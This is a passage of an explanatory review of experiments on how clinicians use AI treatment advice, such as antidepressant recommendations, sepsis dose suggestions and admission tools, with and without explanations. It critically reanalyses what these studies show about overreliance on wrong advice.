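To score the answers, five academic psychopharmacologists rated 24 antidepressants for each vignette as the best choice (1), a fair choice (0.5) or the worst choice (0). Each drug's score was the most common of its five ratings, and clinicians received the score of the drug they chose. "Accuracy" in this experiment therefore means agreement with five experts, all from the northeastern United States. No patient took any of the drugs, so the scores cannot show whose choices would have worked better.

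### What wrong advice did

The simulated system scored 0.667 by design, because two in three of its recommendations earned a 1 and the rest earned a 0. The clinicians averaged 0.357 without advice and 0.356 with it. The system did far better than the clinicians by the experts' standard, but its advice did not improve their choices overall.

Correct recommendations raised the average to 0.384, a gain small enough to be due to chance. Incorrect recommendations lowered it to 0.299, a drop that was statistically significant (p = 0.0018) but small (Cohen's d = 0.16). Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect.

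These averages suggest that clinicians ignored most of the advice. Suppose that clinicians who followed a recommendation would otherwise have averaged the usual 0.357. Following right advice would then add 0.643 to their average, so the rise to 0.384 means that right advice changed about 4% of choices. Following wrong advice would subtract 0.357, so the fall to 0.299 means that wrong advice changed about 16%. Both estimates are rough, and the one for right advice could plausibly be twice as high. The system was right two times in three but gave no benefit, because the four wrong recommendations lowered clinicians' scores about as much in total as the eight right ones raised them.

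### Did the explanations make it worse?

The table gives the average scores for each explanation condition, with 95% confidence intervals for wrong advice. In the last column, right advice has twice the weight of wrong advice, as in the experiment. The average score without advice was 0.357 (interval 0.333 to 0.381).

| Explanation | Right advice | Wrong advice | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
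| None | 0.394 | 0.298 (0.250 to 0.345) | 0.362 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 (0.262 to 0.359) | 0.342 |
| Feature-based | 0.397 | 0.262 (0.214 to 0.310) | 0.352 |
| Heuristic-based | 0.390 | 0.327 (0.277 to 0.376) | 0.369 |

Clinicians did worst when wrong advice came with a feature-based explanation. They scored 0.262, significantly lower than the 0.357 in the no-advice condition after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.004, d = 0.28). Jacobs and colleagues report no other significant difference among the explanation types.

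But that comparison is with no advice at all, so the drop of 0.095 combines the effects of the wrong recommendation and the explanation. Wrong advice with no explanation lowered the score by 0.059, about three fifths of the drop. The explanation may have added the remaining 0.036, the gap between 0.298 and 0.262, which is the bottom-row comparison in the four-cell table.

A gap of 0.036 could easily be due to chance. The published intervals imply a 95% interval for the gap of roughly −0.03 to 0.10, which ranges from a slight benefit to considerable harm. This estimate treats the two sets of answers as independent, but the same clinicians gave both, which would probably narrow the interval. To exclude zero, a clinician's scores in the two conditions would need a correlation of about 0.7, which is unlikely when each score comes from a single question about a randomly chosen vignette.

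The paper also reports a significant overall effect of explanation type when the advice was wrong (p = 0.004). That test has the same weakness, because one of the five groups it compares is the no-advice condition. The result could therefore be significant even if wrong advice did equal harm under all four explanation conditions. A rough test of the four wrong-advice scores alone gives a p-value of about 0.3, so differences this large would be unsurprising if explanation type had no effect.

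The results for correct recommendations also cast doubt on the idea that listing features made recommendations more persuasive. If it had, clinicians should have followed the correct ones more often too, but they scored about the same with the features (0.397) as without any explanation (0.394). This evidence is weak because correct recommendations changed few choices under any condition.

The scores also measure only indirectly whether clinicians followed the advice. A clinician could score 0 by choosing the recommended drug or another bad one, and a clinician who relied on the system by choosing the second drug on its list could score well. The paper does not report how often clinicians chose the incorrectly recommended drug under each explanation condition. If the whole drop in scores came from clinicians switching to that drug, then by the earlier arithmetic, wrong advice would have changed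 about 17% of choices without an explanation and 27% with the feature-based explanation.

An increase of that size would matter in a clinic, but the experiment was too small to confirm it or rule it out. The researchers calculated that 200 participants would give a good chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2. The difference between incorrect recommendations with and without explanations is about half that, so a reliable test would need roughly four times as many clinicians.

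The common claim therefore goes further than the evidence. The experiment shows that wrong advice lowered accuracy and that none of the explanations detectably prevented this, but not whether feature-based explanations made clinicians follow wrong advice more often. The claim in the paper's abstract is limited to comparing the feature-based result with the no-advice condition, but according to the discussion, explanations can make overreliance worse. Jacobs goes further in a slide, describing feature-based explanations as "considered more helpful, but reduced accuracy". The published ratings don't support "considered more helpful" either. When the advice was wrong, clinicians rated its helpfulness 3.48 out of 5 with the features and 3.38 with no explanation, and the differences among the four conditions were well within chance (p = 0.573).

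Jacobs and colleagues suggest that the feature-based explanations did badly because they contained less information than the prescribing rules. They cite earlier research in which people found explanations with fewer causes more probable. The hypothesis is reasonable, and the gap between the two kinds of explanation (0.262 against 0.327) is the largest in the wrong-advice column, but this gap is not statistically significant either.

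*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of a 2026 *Nature Medicine* study of skin photographs, found that wrong advice lowered lay people's accuracy by 21.1 percentage points when a language model explained it and by 14.6 points without an explanation. Wrong advice barely affected the 153 primary care physicians, who had little accuracy to lose because they had correctly named only 11.5% of the conditions unaided.

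### Limits of the design

Because there was no model, the four highlighted items did not describe any calculation. The experiment therefore can't show how often real attributions would help clinicians catch a mistake. It also can't show how often real scores beside each drug would help, since a real model's scores might have indicated more uncertainty about some of its wrong recommendations.

Labelling each recommendation as coming from a different model stopped clinicians from forming a view of the system's accuracy. This made the comparison cleaner, because one absurd recommendation was less likely to make a clinician distrust the next. But doctors who use one tool for months can learn where it tends to fail, whereas clinicians in the experiment had to judge a new tool at every question. The same group advised designers against requiring this after the co-design sessions reported in *Designing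 AI for Trust and Collaboration in Time-Constrained Medical Decisions* (Jacobs, He and colleagues, 2021).

Each clinician answered 17 questions based on five vignettes, so they saw each vignette three or four times on average. The researchers changed the patient's name and age each time, keeping the age between 33 and 43. A clinician who recognized a case might have repeated an earlier answer regardless of the new advice. Because the order was random, clinicians also gave some of their no-advice answers after seeing a recommendation for the same case. Both problems would tend to shrink the measured effects of advice. The analysis adjusted for vignette and display order, but that doesn't remove the effect of remembering earlier answers or advice. Five vignettes also provide limited evidence about prescribing in general, because one unusually tempting wrong drug could account for much of the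 result.

The clinicians saw the advice before giving any answer of their own, so the experiment couldn't measure weight of advice or show which clinicians gave up a good choice because of the system.

Parts of the analysis changed before publication. An earlier report on the same 220 clinicians, *Integrating AI Recommendations into the Pharmacologic Management of Major Depressive Disorder* (Jacobs, Perlis and colleagues, 2019), scored the drugs on a four-point scale from 0 to 3, while the later paper used a three-point scale. On the four-point scale, clinicians averaged 1.691 without advice, 1.754 with right advice and 1.573 with wrong advice. Wrong advice lowered the average score by about 0.15 standard deviations, nearly the same as on the three-point scale, so the main finding doesn't depend on the scoring.

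One factor listed in the 2019 report, whether the recommended drug was commonly prescribed, is missing from the 2021 paper. This could matter a good deal, because a psychiatrist may accept a familiar drug without much thought and look harder at an unusual one, whatever explanation comes with it.

### Confidence, usefulness and familiarity with machine learning

The clinicians' confidence hardly changed with the quality of their decisions. It averaged 3.67 out of 5 without advice, 3.65 with correct advice and 3.62 with wrong advice. Accuracy was lowest when wrong advice came with a feature-based explanation, but confidence was again 3.67.

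Clinicians rated correct recommendations as more useful than incorrect ones (3.52 versus 3.40). The difference was statistically significant but very small (d = 0.11), and recommendations that named one of the worst available drugs still scored above the midpoint of the scale. A hospital using these ratings to choose a display would have learned almost nothing about which one was associated with the poorest decisions.

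The results on familiarity with machine learning are harder to interpret. Clinicians who said they were "not at all familiar" with machine learning chose a treatment that matched the recommendation 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who were "extremely familiar". Jacobs and colleagues conclude that experience with machine learning may make clinicians less willing to use its recommendations. But clinicians who reported more familiarity also tended to rate the recommendations as more useful (a correlation of 0.317), and they tended to be slightly more confident (0.129) and slightly less accurate (−0.188).

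Oddly, the people who found the advice most useful followed it least. A match rate of 5% is also close to the 4% expected from picking at random from the 24 rated drugs. Even a clinician who ignored the system would probably match it more often than that, because two thirds of its recommendations were drugs that the experts considered best.

Careless answers could be part of the reason. The researchers recruited through social media over two days in August 2019, asked participants to pass the invitation on, and gave each a $20 gift card. They excluded people who reported less than a year of prescribing or gave no specialty, but the paper describes no check of credentials. Of the 220 participants, 96 said they were very or extremely familiar with machine learning, which seems high for a group of mostly psychiatrists. This doesn't prove that any answers were unreliable, but if some were, they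 would have lowered the clinicians' baseline score and made any real effect of the explanations harder to detect.

### A trial with real patients

In 2026 a randomized trial in Brazil, Canada and the UK tested another antidepressant tool, called PETRUSHKA, against usual care. After eight weeks, 17% of patients in the PETRUSHKA group had stopped their drug, compared with 27% under usual care, according to Psychiatric News Alert's *Patients Are More Likely to Continue Antidepressants Chosen by a Decision-Support Tool* (2026). PETRUSHKA patients also reported milder depression and anxiety at 24 weeks, but many of these data were missing, and assessors who didn't know patients' groups found no significant difference in symptoms. Psychiatric Times' *Antidepressant Treatment Personalized by Preference, Not Pharmacogenomics* (2026) reports that the benefit was clear in primary care, where 16% of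 PETRUSHKA patients stopped their drug, compared with 28% under usual care, but not among psychiatrists' patients. Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression*, describe the tool's output as a ranked list of drugs, based on predicted outcomes and the side effects the patient most wants to avoid. Their outline of the algorithm does not include an attribution explanation. The trial compared the whole tool with usual care, so it cannot show whether explaining the ranking would help or harm.

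## Experiments with intensive care doctors treating sepsis

In the antidepressant experiment, a panel of experts decided which drugs counted as good choices. Intensive care doctors treating sepsis seldom have such a standard, so researchers have mostly measured how much a model's advice changes the dose, not whether the new dose is better. Three experiments showed doctors explanations with the advice. Two found that explained advice changed treatment about as much as unexplained advice, and the third recorded where doctors looked. None could show whether explanations make doctors follow wrong advice more often.

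### Fluids, vasopressors and the AI Clinician

Sepsis widens the blood vessels and makes them leak, so blood pressure falls and the organs get too little blood. Doctors treat this with intravenous fluid, which refills the circulation, and vasopressors such as noradrenaline, which narrow the vessels and raise blood pressure. Excess fluid can collect in the lungs, and too much vasopressor makes a failing heart pump against more resistance. The doctor has to choose a dose of each for the next hour or so, then reassess the patient.

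*Artificial intelligence in health care*, a 2020 article on accountability and safety, describes the traditional approach to treating sepsis. Doctors aim for a mean arterial pressure of at least 65 mmHg. They first give fluid, usually at least 30 ml per kilogram of body weight (about two litres for a 70 kg adult), and add a vasopressor if the patient is still in shock. But a single pressure target doesn't suit everyone, and specialists still disagree about the balance between fluid and vasopressors.

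The dispute is hard to settle because each patient receives only one course of treatment, so nobody sees what another dose would have done. Survival weeks later also depends on dozens of doses, not just one hour's choice. Doctors who look at the same patient therefore disagree a good deal. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 US critical care physicians to treat complex cases on paper. Without advice, the physicians between them chose an average of 7.7 different treatments per case, out of 14 to 16 on offer.

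The AI Clinician is a model that suggests doses of fluid and vasopressor for patients with sepsis, whereas a sepsis alert warns staff that a patient may have the condition. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues built the model from 17,083 admissions (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*, 2018). They divided each patient's record into four-hour blocks, described each block with 48 variables, and used a clustering algorithm to sort the blocks into 750 groups of similar patients, called states. Five dose levels for fluid and five for vasopressor gave 25 possible treatments. They then used reinforcement learning, which estimates the long-run result of a series of decisions, to find the treatment in each state with the best expected survival at 90 days. For a new patient, the software finds the state whose average values are closest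 to the patient's and looks up the treatment with the highest score.

In past records from 128 other hospitals, mortality was lowest among patients whose doses had been close to the model's suggestions. This is weak evidence that the suggestions save lives, because the sickest patients may need unusual doses and are more likely to die whatever they receive. The model generally suggested less fluid and more vasopressor than patients received in normal practice, and would have had them on vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. *Impact of XAI dose suggestions on the prescriptions of ICU doctors* (Nagendran, Gordon and Faisal, 2022) reports that four UK intensive care units had begun a prospective evaluation by 2022.

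When a doctor disagrees with this model, either could be right. The model's recommendation might be better than the treatment doctors usually give, or it might be based on a misleading pattern in old records. An explanation would be especially valuable here if it helped doctors tell which.

### Dose suggestions with and without a feature list

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) tested 86 intensive care doctors with a median of 11 years' clinical experience. Each doctor worked through 16 cases on a computer, the first four for practice. The cases came from real records, and the screen resembled the electronic charts that UK doctors use. For each patient, the doctor entered doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour.

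Each doctor saw different patients under four conditions. In the no-advice condition, the screen showed only the patient's data. In the peer condition, it also showed a chart of the doses that other doctors had given to patients in the same state. In the AI condition, it showed the patient's data and the AI Clinician's suggested doses as text. In the fourth condition, it also explained those doses by listing the five top-ranked features. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could compare the doses they chose for that patient with and without each kind of information.

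The software ranked features by how close the patient's value was to the average for the patient's state. The five features were therefore not SHAP values, and they did not show what had raised or lowered the dose. The reasoning was that the model's advice applies best to a patient who is typical of the state, so the most typical values best explain why the patient belongs there. But this can produce odd lists. Suppose patients in one state have a normal average sodium of 140 and a high average lactate of 4. A patient with a sodium of 140 and a lactate of 6 matches the state exactly on sodium and poorly on lactate. Sodium would rank first, though doctors would not start or stop a vasopressor because of it. Several participants remarked that the listed variables seemed physiologically implausible.

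The table gives the average difference in dose from the no-advice condition. Vasopressor doses are in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute.

| Information shown | Change in fluid (ml per hour) | Change in vasopressor |
|---|---|---|
| Peers' doses | 70 (p = 0.872) | 0.04 (p = 0.201) |
| AI suggestion | 90 (p = 0.002) | 0.05 (p = 0.010) |
| AI suggestion with feature list | 85 (p = 0.007) | 0.05 (p = 0.002) |

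The AI's suggestions changed doctors' prescriptions, but adding the feature list did not increase the effect. For fluid, the effect was 5 ml an hour smaller with the list than without it (last two rows). If the published standard deviations (83 and 60 ml an hour) describe the variation across the experiment's 24 patients, a rough 95% interval for this difference runs from about 47 ml an hour less with the list to 37 ml more. A large extra effect from the list is unlikely, but the experiment could have missed a moderate one.

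The vasopressor result is less certain than its p-values suggest, because the 2023 analysis didn't correct for multiple comparisons and Nagendran and colleagues' 2022 report, which covered 85 doctors, found a significant shift for fluid but not for vasopressor. The table also doesn't establish that doctors prefer AI advice to their colleagues' advice. The averages for peers and AI are fairly close, and peers' doses were probably closer to what the doctors would have prescribed anyway, so the doctors had less room to adjust toward them.

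Some details suggest that the doctors paid the list little attention. They took an average of 79 seconds per case with the AI's suggestion alone and 83 seconds with the list as well, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rated the explanations' usefulness low afterwards, with doctors in training giving an average of 2.22 on a scale of 1 to 5 and consultants 1.97. Nagendran and colleagues suggest that the null result could also have other causes. The AI's suggestion alone may already have persuaded everyone open to persuasion, or tired participants may have settled early on a rule for using or skipping the explanation.

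Doctors who rated the explanations as more useful did not prescribe closer to the explained suggestions. Enthusiasm for AI, measured before the experiment, also barely predicted adherence. As in the antidepressant experiment, self-reports would have been a poor guide to how the display affected prescribing.

Advice also made doctors' prescriptions more varied when the suggested dose was higher than what unadvised doctors gave, and less varied when it was lower. This may be partly because doses can't fall below zero, so low doses have less room to vary. Either way, a hospital can't count on such a tool to make practice more uniform.

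### Where doctors look when the advice is dangerous

The same research group then ran an experiment in a hospital simulation suite instead of on a laptop, and this time some of the AI's advice was plainly bad. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), 19 physicians each examined six simulated patients with sepsis while wearing glasses that recorded where they were looking. The room had a mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart, a nurse played by one of the researchers, and a 60-inch screen for the AI.

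After assessing each patient, the physician named a dose of fluid and of vasopressor. The screen then showed a recommendation, and the physician could keep or change the doses. Four of the six recommendations were safe and two were unsafe, meaning extreme over- or underdosing. In one case, the unsafe recommendation would have sharply raised the vasopressor dose for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves. The researchers invented all the recommendations. They tested the cases on other doctors beforehand, and 93% of those doctors' judgments agreed with the researchers' safe and unsafe labels.

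Each recommendation came with four explanations at once, one in each corner of the screen:

- a sentence on how much better the recommended treatment was than the alternatives, by the system's own scoring
- the predicted change in short-term mortality after the change of dose
- the five most important features
- the three past patients who had most influenced the recommendation

The researchers counted fixations, the moments when the eye holds still on one spot. Physicians made an average of 962 fixations on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe, 37% more than the 704 they made when it was safe (p = 0.002). They made an average of 94 fixations on the explanations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe. Nagendran and colleagues attribute the extra attention almost entirely to the recommendation itself, and conclude that the explanations did not clearly protect physicians from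 bad advice.

The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weak. The explanations drew about 25% more fixations under unsafe advice, but the published intervals imply that the true change is between a loss of 4 fixations and a gain of 42. Fixations on the whole screen rose by 37%, and the same rise for the explanations would be a gain of 28, which is within that range. The data are therefore equally consistent with physicians ignoring the explanations when it mattered and with their attention to the explanations growing in step with their attention to everything else. According to the paper, the sample was too small to detect a difference here. The eye-tracking glasses failed for half of the 38 physicians, and only six of the remaining 19 were senior.

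The explanations for a given patient were also identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, a problem that a larger sample would not have solved. The researchers did this to keep the experiment small, and they list it among its limitations. People who expect explanations to help catch errors assume that wrong advice tends to come with reasons that look wrong, but that could not happen in this simulation. Nothing in the explanations could have revealed that the advice was unsafe, so it was sensible for a physician to glance at them and go back to the patient's blood pressure.

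This flaw could also occur in practice. An explanation like the one in the 2023 experiment describes why the AI Clinician put a patient in a particular state. If a faulty update changed the recommended dose for that state from sensible to dangerous, the list of features beside it would stay the same.

Physicians rated the explanations 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, much more favourably than the doctors in the 2023 experiment rated theirs. The ratings for each type of explanation again did not correlate with behaviour, in this case how often a physician had looked at that type.

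### Rejecting advice and still moving towards it

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, analysed the decisions of all 38 physicians in the simulation. The physicians had to say whether they would stop a machine from carrying out each recommendation. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92% when it includes cases where physicians asked for a senior colleague's opinion.

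These figures are reassuring, but only for advice that most specialists would recognize as extreme. Physicians would presumably miss subtler errors more often. The physicians in the study also had no other patients to attend to and no time pressure, and they knew that nobody had yet tested the system prospectively.

Physicians changed the vasopressor dose by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. Weight of advice, the fraction of the way they moved toward the suggestion, did not differ significantly. But unsafe advice was usually much further from the physician's first answer, so moving the same fraction could mean a much bigger change in dose. Suppose a doctor starts at 0.10, sees a dangerous suggestion of 0.50 and settles on 0.18. The weight of advice is only 0.2, and the doctor would truthfully say that the suggestion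 should be stopped, but the patient would still get almost twice the vasopressor the doctor first intended.

Requests for a second opinion rose from 40% before the advice to 57% after unsafe advice. Physicians who moved their doses most towards the unsafe advice tended to ask for one, so in a real unit a senior colleague might have corrected some of these doses. Physicians looked at the chart and the monitor no more after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one. They may have remembered the findings well enough from a few minutes earlier, or the advice may have been so extreme that checking seemed pointless.

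In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse then made three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. Of the 38 physicians, 36 kept to their decision. The other two, both junior, had correctly rejected the unsafe treatment but then agreed to let it go ahead. The on-screen explanations did not prevent this.

### Thinking aloud over real cases

Doses and eye movements show little about a doctor's reasons. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while making treatment decisions. Fifteen were attending physicians (the most senior grade), six were advanced practice providers and three were fellows in training. The researchers rebuilt the AI Clinician on newer records and used its actual recommendations for four real patients, picking moments when the model's advice differed from what most clinicians had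 done. For each of the two treatments, participants chose whether to start or increase it, stop or decrease it, or leave it unchanged.

Each clinician treated one patient under each of four conditions, always in this order:

| Condition | What the clinician saw |
|---|---|
| No AI | The patient's data only |
| Text only | The recommended doses in a sentence |
| Feature explanation | The recommended doses and a SHAP-based chart of five variables |
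| Alternative treatments | The recommended doses and a chart of five treatments, ranked by the model's score and coloured by how often clinicians had used each |

The feature explanation used actual SHAP values, which makes this one of the few tests of them with clinicians. The values explained why a patient was assigned to one of the 750 states, but not why a treatment was recommended. For each state, the researchers trained a separate model to predict whether a patient belonged to it, and used SHAP to find the variables that most often put patients there. The chart showed the five strongest variables and how far each was from the average. For example, it could show that blood urea nitrogen, a marker of kidney function and hydration, had helped to place a patient in a state, but not why patients in that state should get fluid.

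Some participants noticed the gap. One went against the advice because they could not see why a low blood urea nitrogen would favour fluids over vasopressors. Another had assumed that the recommendation depended on central venous pressure, found that it wasn't on the chart, and described spending extra mental energy guessing where the advice came from. Supporters of explanations hope doctors will reject advice when its explanation makes no sense. In these cases, however, the reasons looked wrong because the chart explained something other than what the doctors wanted to know, which is not evidence that the dose was wrong.

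On a seven-point scale, clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful with the feature explanation than with text only, and 1.08 points higher for how much it improved their confidence in their decision. Both differences were statistically significant. When clinicians rated their confidence in each treatment choice directly, the conditions did not differ significantly. Everyone saw the feature explanation after the text-only version, so having one more case to get used to the tool could also explain the higher ratings.

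Clinicians' agreement with the AI did not follow their ratings. They chose exactly what it recommended about 42% of the time (10 of 24 decisions) in each of the three AI conditions, and 33% of the time (8 of 24) when they couldn't see the recommendation. These samples are far too small to rule out an effect of either chart. Much of the agreement would have happened anyway, since in two of the four cases most attending physicians working without the AI chose the treatment it recommended.

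The advice may have influenced decisions in ways that the agreement rate did not capture. Decisions matched the attending physicians' majority choice 63% of the time without the AI and 50% of the time with it. Of the 36 AI-assisted decisions that differed from the majority choice, only six fully matched the AI's recommendation. If the shift was real, clinicians using the AI departed from usual practice more often, but mostly without fully following its recommendation.

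### Ignore, negotiate, consider, rely

Sivaraman and colleagues sorted the participants into four groups by how they responded to the advice in their three AI-assisted cases.

Seven clinicians ignored the recommendations. They based their 21 decisions on the patient's data and changed none of them. In three of those decisions, the clinician said nothing about the recommendation. When they discussed it, they tended to criticize it, and a few said it had made them doubt a decision which they then kept.

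Negotiation was the most common pattern, with twelve clinicians. They set the advice aside in half of their 36 decisions and took the parts they found convincing in the others. In 14 decisions they accepted the recommendation for one treatment but not the other. One clinician, for example, decided to start a vasopressor as the AI advised, then rechecked the record and saw that the patient had received no fluid. "I would probably give a little fluid too," the clinician said. Another accepted a recommended vasopressor but preferred to give fluid first and add the vasopressor within a couple of hours if the patient didn't respond. A yes-or-no measure of agreement would count that as a rejection, although the patient might well end up on the recommended drug.

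Three clinicians either accepted or rejected the AI's advice as a whole. They tended to defer to it when they were unsure. One was ambivalent about a patient with slightly low blood pressure and said, "We can do what the AI recommends", but rejected another suggestion outright. The last two clinicians relied on the AI, accepting some part of its advice in every case. Both were attending physicians, so inexperience does not explain their reliance.

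Negotiators rated the recommendations 4.6 out of 7 for usefulness, while everyone else rated them 2.8. The feature chart was of limited help to negotiators because it applied to the recommendation as a whole, and they were judging it piece by piece. Across all four patterns, eleven of the 24 participants said a helpful next step would be a bedside assessment, such as an ultrasound or raising the patient's legs to see whether the extra blood returning to the heart improves the circulation. One would have used the results to settle a disagreement with the AI over how much fluid to give. The size of the suggested doses put some participants off. One said of a recommended 75 ml of fluid over four hours, "To me that's like sprinkling water on her."

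### What each design can show about overreliance

To test for overreliance, an experiment must show doctors advice known to be wrong, both with and without an explanation. None of the three experiments did this.

| | Nagendran and colleagues, 2023 | Nagendran and colleagues, 2024 | Sivaraman and colleagues, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 86 doctors | 19 physicians with eye-tracking data | 24 clinicians |
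| **Source of advice** | Real model | Invented by researchers | Real model |
| **Explanation** | Five features typical of the patient's state | Four types together, invented | SHAP for the patient's state, or ranked alternatives |
| **Same kind of advice without explanation** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Advice labelled right or wrong** | No | Yes, safe or unsafe | No |
| **Main measure** | Change in dose | Gaze | Agreement and spoken reasoning |

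The 2023 dose experiment best isolates the effect of the explanation, because doctors chose doses after seeing the same model's suggestions with and without the feature list. But nobody scored whether the suggestions were right. The researchers chose some patients because the AI's doses resembled usual practice and others because they didn't, although an unusual dose isn't necessarily wrong. So when a doctor moved 90 ml towards the AI's suggestion, we can't tell whether the new dose was better or worse.

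The simulation included wrong advice, which the dose experiment did not, and its physicians gave an answer before seeing the advice. Its results can therefore be used to measure how often physicians accept dangerous suggestions and how far their answers move towards them. Because every recommendation came with all four explanations, the effect of the explanations can't be isolated. Without them, the share of physicians who would have stopped unsafe advice might have been 70% or 90% instead of 83%.

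The think-aloud study does not give a rate of overreliance, but it does suggest how experiments could mismeasure clinicians' responses to advice. If half of clinicians consider the parts of a recommendation separately and follow only some, an experiment that offers only "accept" and "reject" will misdescribe what they do. So will an experiment that records a single dose and ignores what the doctor plans to do an hour later.

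### How an average can hide opposite effects

The finding that a feature list moved doses no further is not evidence that explanations are harmless, because it is an average over right and wrong suggestions. In the invented figures below, half of the suggestions are right and half are wrong, and each number is how far doctors move their doses towards the suggestion, in ml of fluid per hour.

| | Right advice | Wrong advice | Average |
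|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Explanation that helps | 120 | 60 | 90 |
| Explanation that harms | 60 | 120 | 90 |

An experiment that recorded only the last column would show no effect in any of the three cases. The dose experiment's main measure also ignored direction. It treated a dose 50 ml above the no-advice average the same as one 50 ml below it, so movement away from the AI's suggestion would have looked like influence too.

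Opposite effects of this kind occur with real doctors. The 2026 experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues compared ways of presenting advice and did not test attribution explanations. Unlike the earlier studies, it had a panel of five sepsis experts score every possible treatment in advance. The advice came from a newer model that did well on ordinary patients and poorly on complex ones. The model's top recommendation was optimal in only 31.8% of decisions.

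The researchers counted how often physicians picked a treatment adjacent to the recommended one, meaning at most one step away on a grid of fluid and vasopressor doses. The overall rate was almost the same without advice (33.3%) as with a single recommendation (33.2%), but the change depended on the quality of the advice. Adjacent choices fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when the advice was good and rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when it was poor. The rise was not statistically significant on its own (p = 0.09), but the difference between the two changes was (p < 0.001).

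When the advice was poor, treatments adjacent to the AI's recommendation were much more likely to be optimal than those further away, so many physicians seem to have started from a weak suggestion and improved on it. Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose optimally 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for those without advice, but this difference was not significant after correction (p = 0.077). The single-recommendation group also showed signs of overreliance. They chose the exact treatment the AI recommended 18.8 percentage points more often than they would have unaided, and this increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor.

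Physicians who saw two or three treatments to consider chose optimally 47.9% of the time, almost the same as without advice. One said it was "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". Physicians who saw only treatments to avoid chose optimally 42.9% of the time, significantly less often than with a single recommendation.

These results make the negotiation in the think-aloud study look more promising, because adjusting a recommendation can improve it, though it can also make a good one worse. The clinician who added fluid to the vasopressor the AI recommended may have done either. Because the study did not score treatments, it cannot show whether the feature chart made such improvements more or less likely.

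## Experiments on admission, diagnosis and antibiotic decisions

Specialists seldom agree on the right dose for a patient with sepsis. But admitting a patient, or switching one from intravenous to oral antibiotics, is a yes-or-no choice, which researchers can at least check against an expert's verdict or what the hospital did. Three experiments on such choices included advice that was wrong by one of these standards, but none compared the same wrong advice with and without an explanation. A fourth experiment, on predicting heart attacks, compared advice with and without explanations, but all of the advice was correct.

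### More reliance without more trust

For the heart attack experiment in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022) recruited health workers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They analysed answers from 28 people: 20 nurses, five doctors, a health care assistant, a dietetic assistant and an ambulance call dispatcher. Participants read two patients' past diagnoses, visit by visit, and estimated each patient's chance of having a heart attack soon. They then saw a model's forecast and gave a second estimate.

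The forecasts came from Doctor AI, a neural network that predicts future diagnoses from past ones. Participants saw only the forecast for one of the two patients, and for the other they also saw an explanation from a method called Doctor XAI. It showed the diagnoses that had mattered most to the forecast as blue dots, added yellow dots for absent diagnoses that would have changed the forecast, and summarized both in writing. The blue dots resemble a list of important features and the yellow dots resemble a counterfactual explanation, but neither used SHAP values.

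With the forecast alone, the median weight of advice (the fraction of the way a person moves towards the advice) was 0, so more than half of the participants did not change their estimate. With the explanation, the median was 0.31, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.002). A nurse with a weight of 0.31 whose first estimate was 40% would end at about 59%.

Participants reported similar trust in the two displays (p = 0.881), and their confidence in their estimates changed by similar amounts after the advice (p = 0.869). Their intention to use the system did not differ significantly either (p = 0.076). Panigutti and colleagues treat the weight of advice as a sign of implicit trust, so they conclude that the explanation raised implicit but not explicit trust. A simpler reading is that people relied on the system more without trusting it more, which needn't be irrational. The blue dots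 may have drawn a nurse's attention to an old diagnosis she had skimmed past, and that diagnosis is relevant whether or not she trusts the software.

The written comments were similarly split. When participants had only the forecast, 54% asked for an explanation, but many were dissatisfied with the one they got. One doctor said it turned the decision into "more of a lengthy and arduous process".

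But the experiment can't show whether that effect is good or bad in general. The researchers used only patients whose heart attacks the model had correctly predicted, so every move towards the forecast was an improvement. The same blue dots might have moved people just as far towards a false alarm.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The formula ignored the direction of movement, so a participant who lowered their estimate from 60% to 50% after a forecast of a heart attack would score 0.25, as if the forecast had persuaded them. The forecast was only a yes, which the researchers counted as 100%, so someone who went from 40% to 80% would score only 0.67 despite having accepted it for practical purposes. The paper describes randomizing the order of the two displays but not which patient went with which display, so a difference between the patients could explain part of the gap.

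### Two patients whom the tool would have sent home

*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki, Davies and colleagues, 2022) tested CORONET, an online tool that helps staff decide whether a cancer patient with COVID-19 needs to be in hospital. The experiment used true SHAP values and included wrong advice. CORONET's model, an ensemble of decision trees, gives a score from 0 to 3. The tool recommends discharge for scores below 1 and admission for scores above 1. A score above 2.3 suggests a high risk of severe illness.

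Twenty-three health professionals, 18 of them doctors, decided whether to admit or discharge ten invented patients. For the first five patients, they saw CORONET's recommendation and the score on a coloured bar. For the last five, they also saw two charts. One showed SHAP bars for the features that pushed the score towards admission or discharge. The other placed the patient among all the patients used to build the model, coloured by outcome. It showed some of the model's past errors, such as patients who had died despite scores below the admission threshold.

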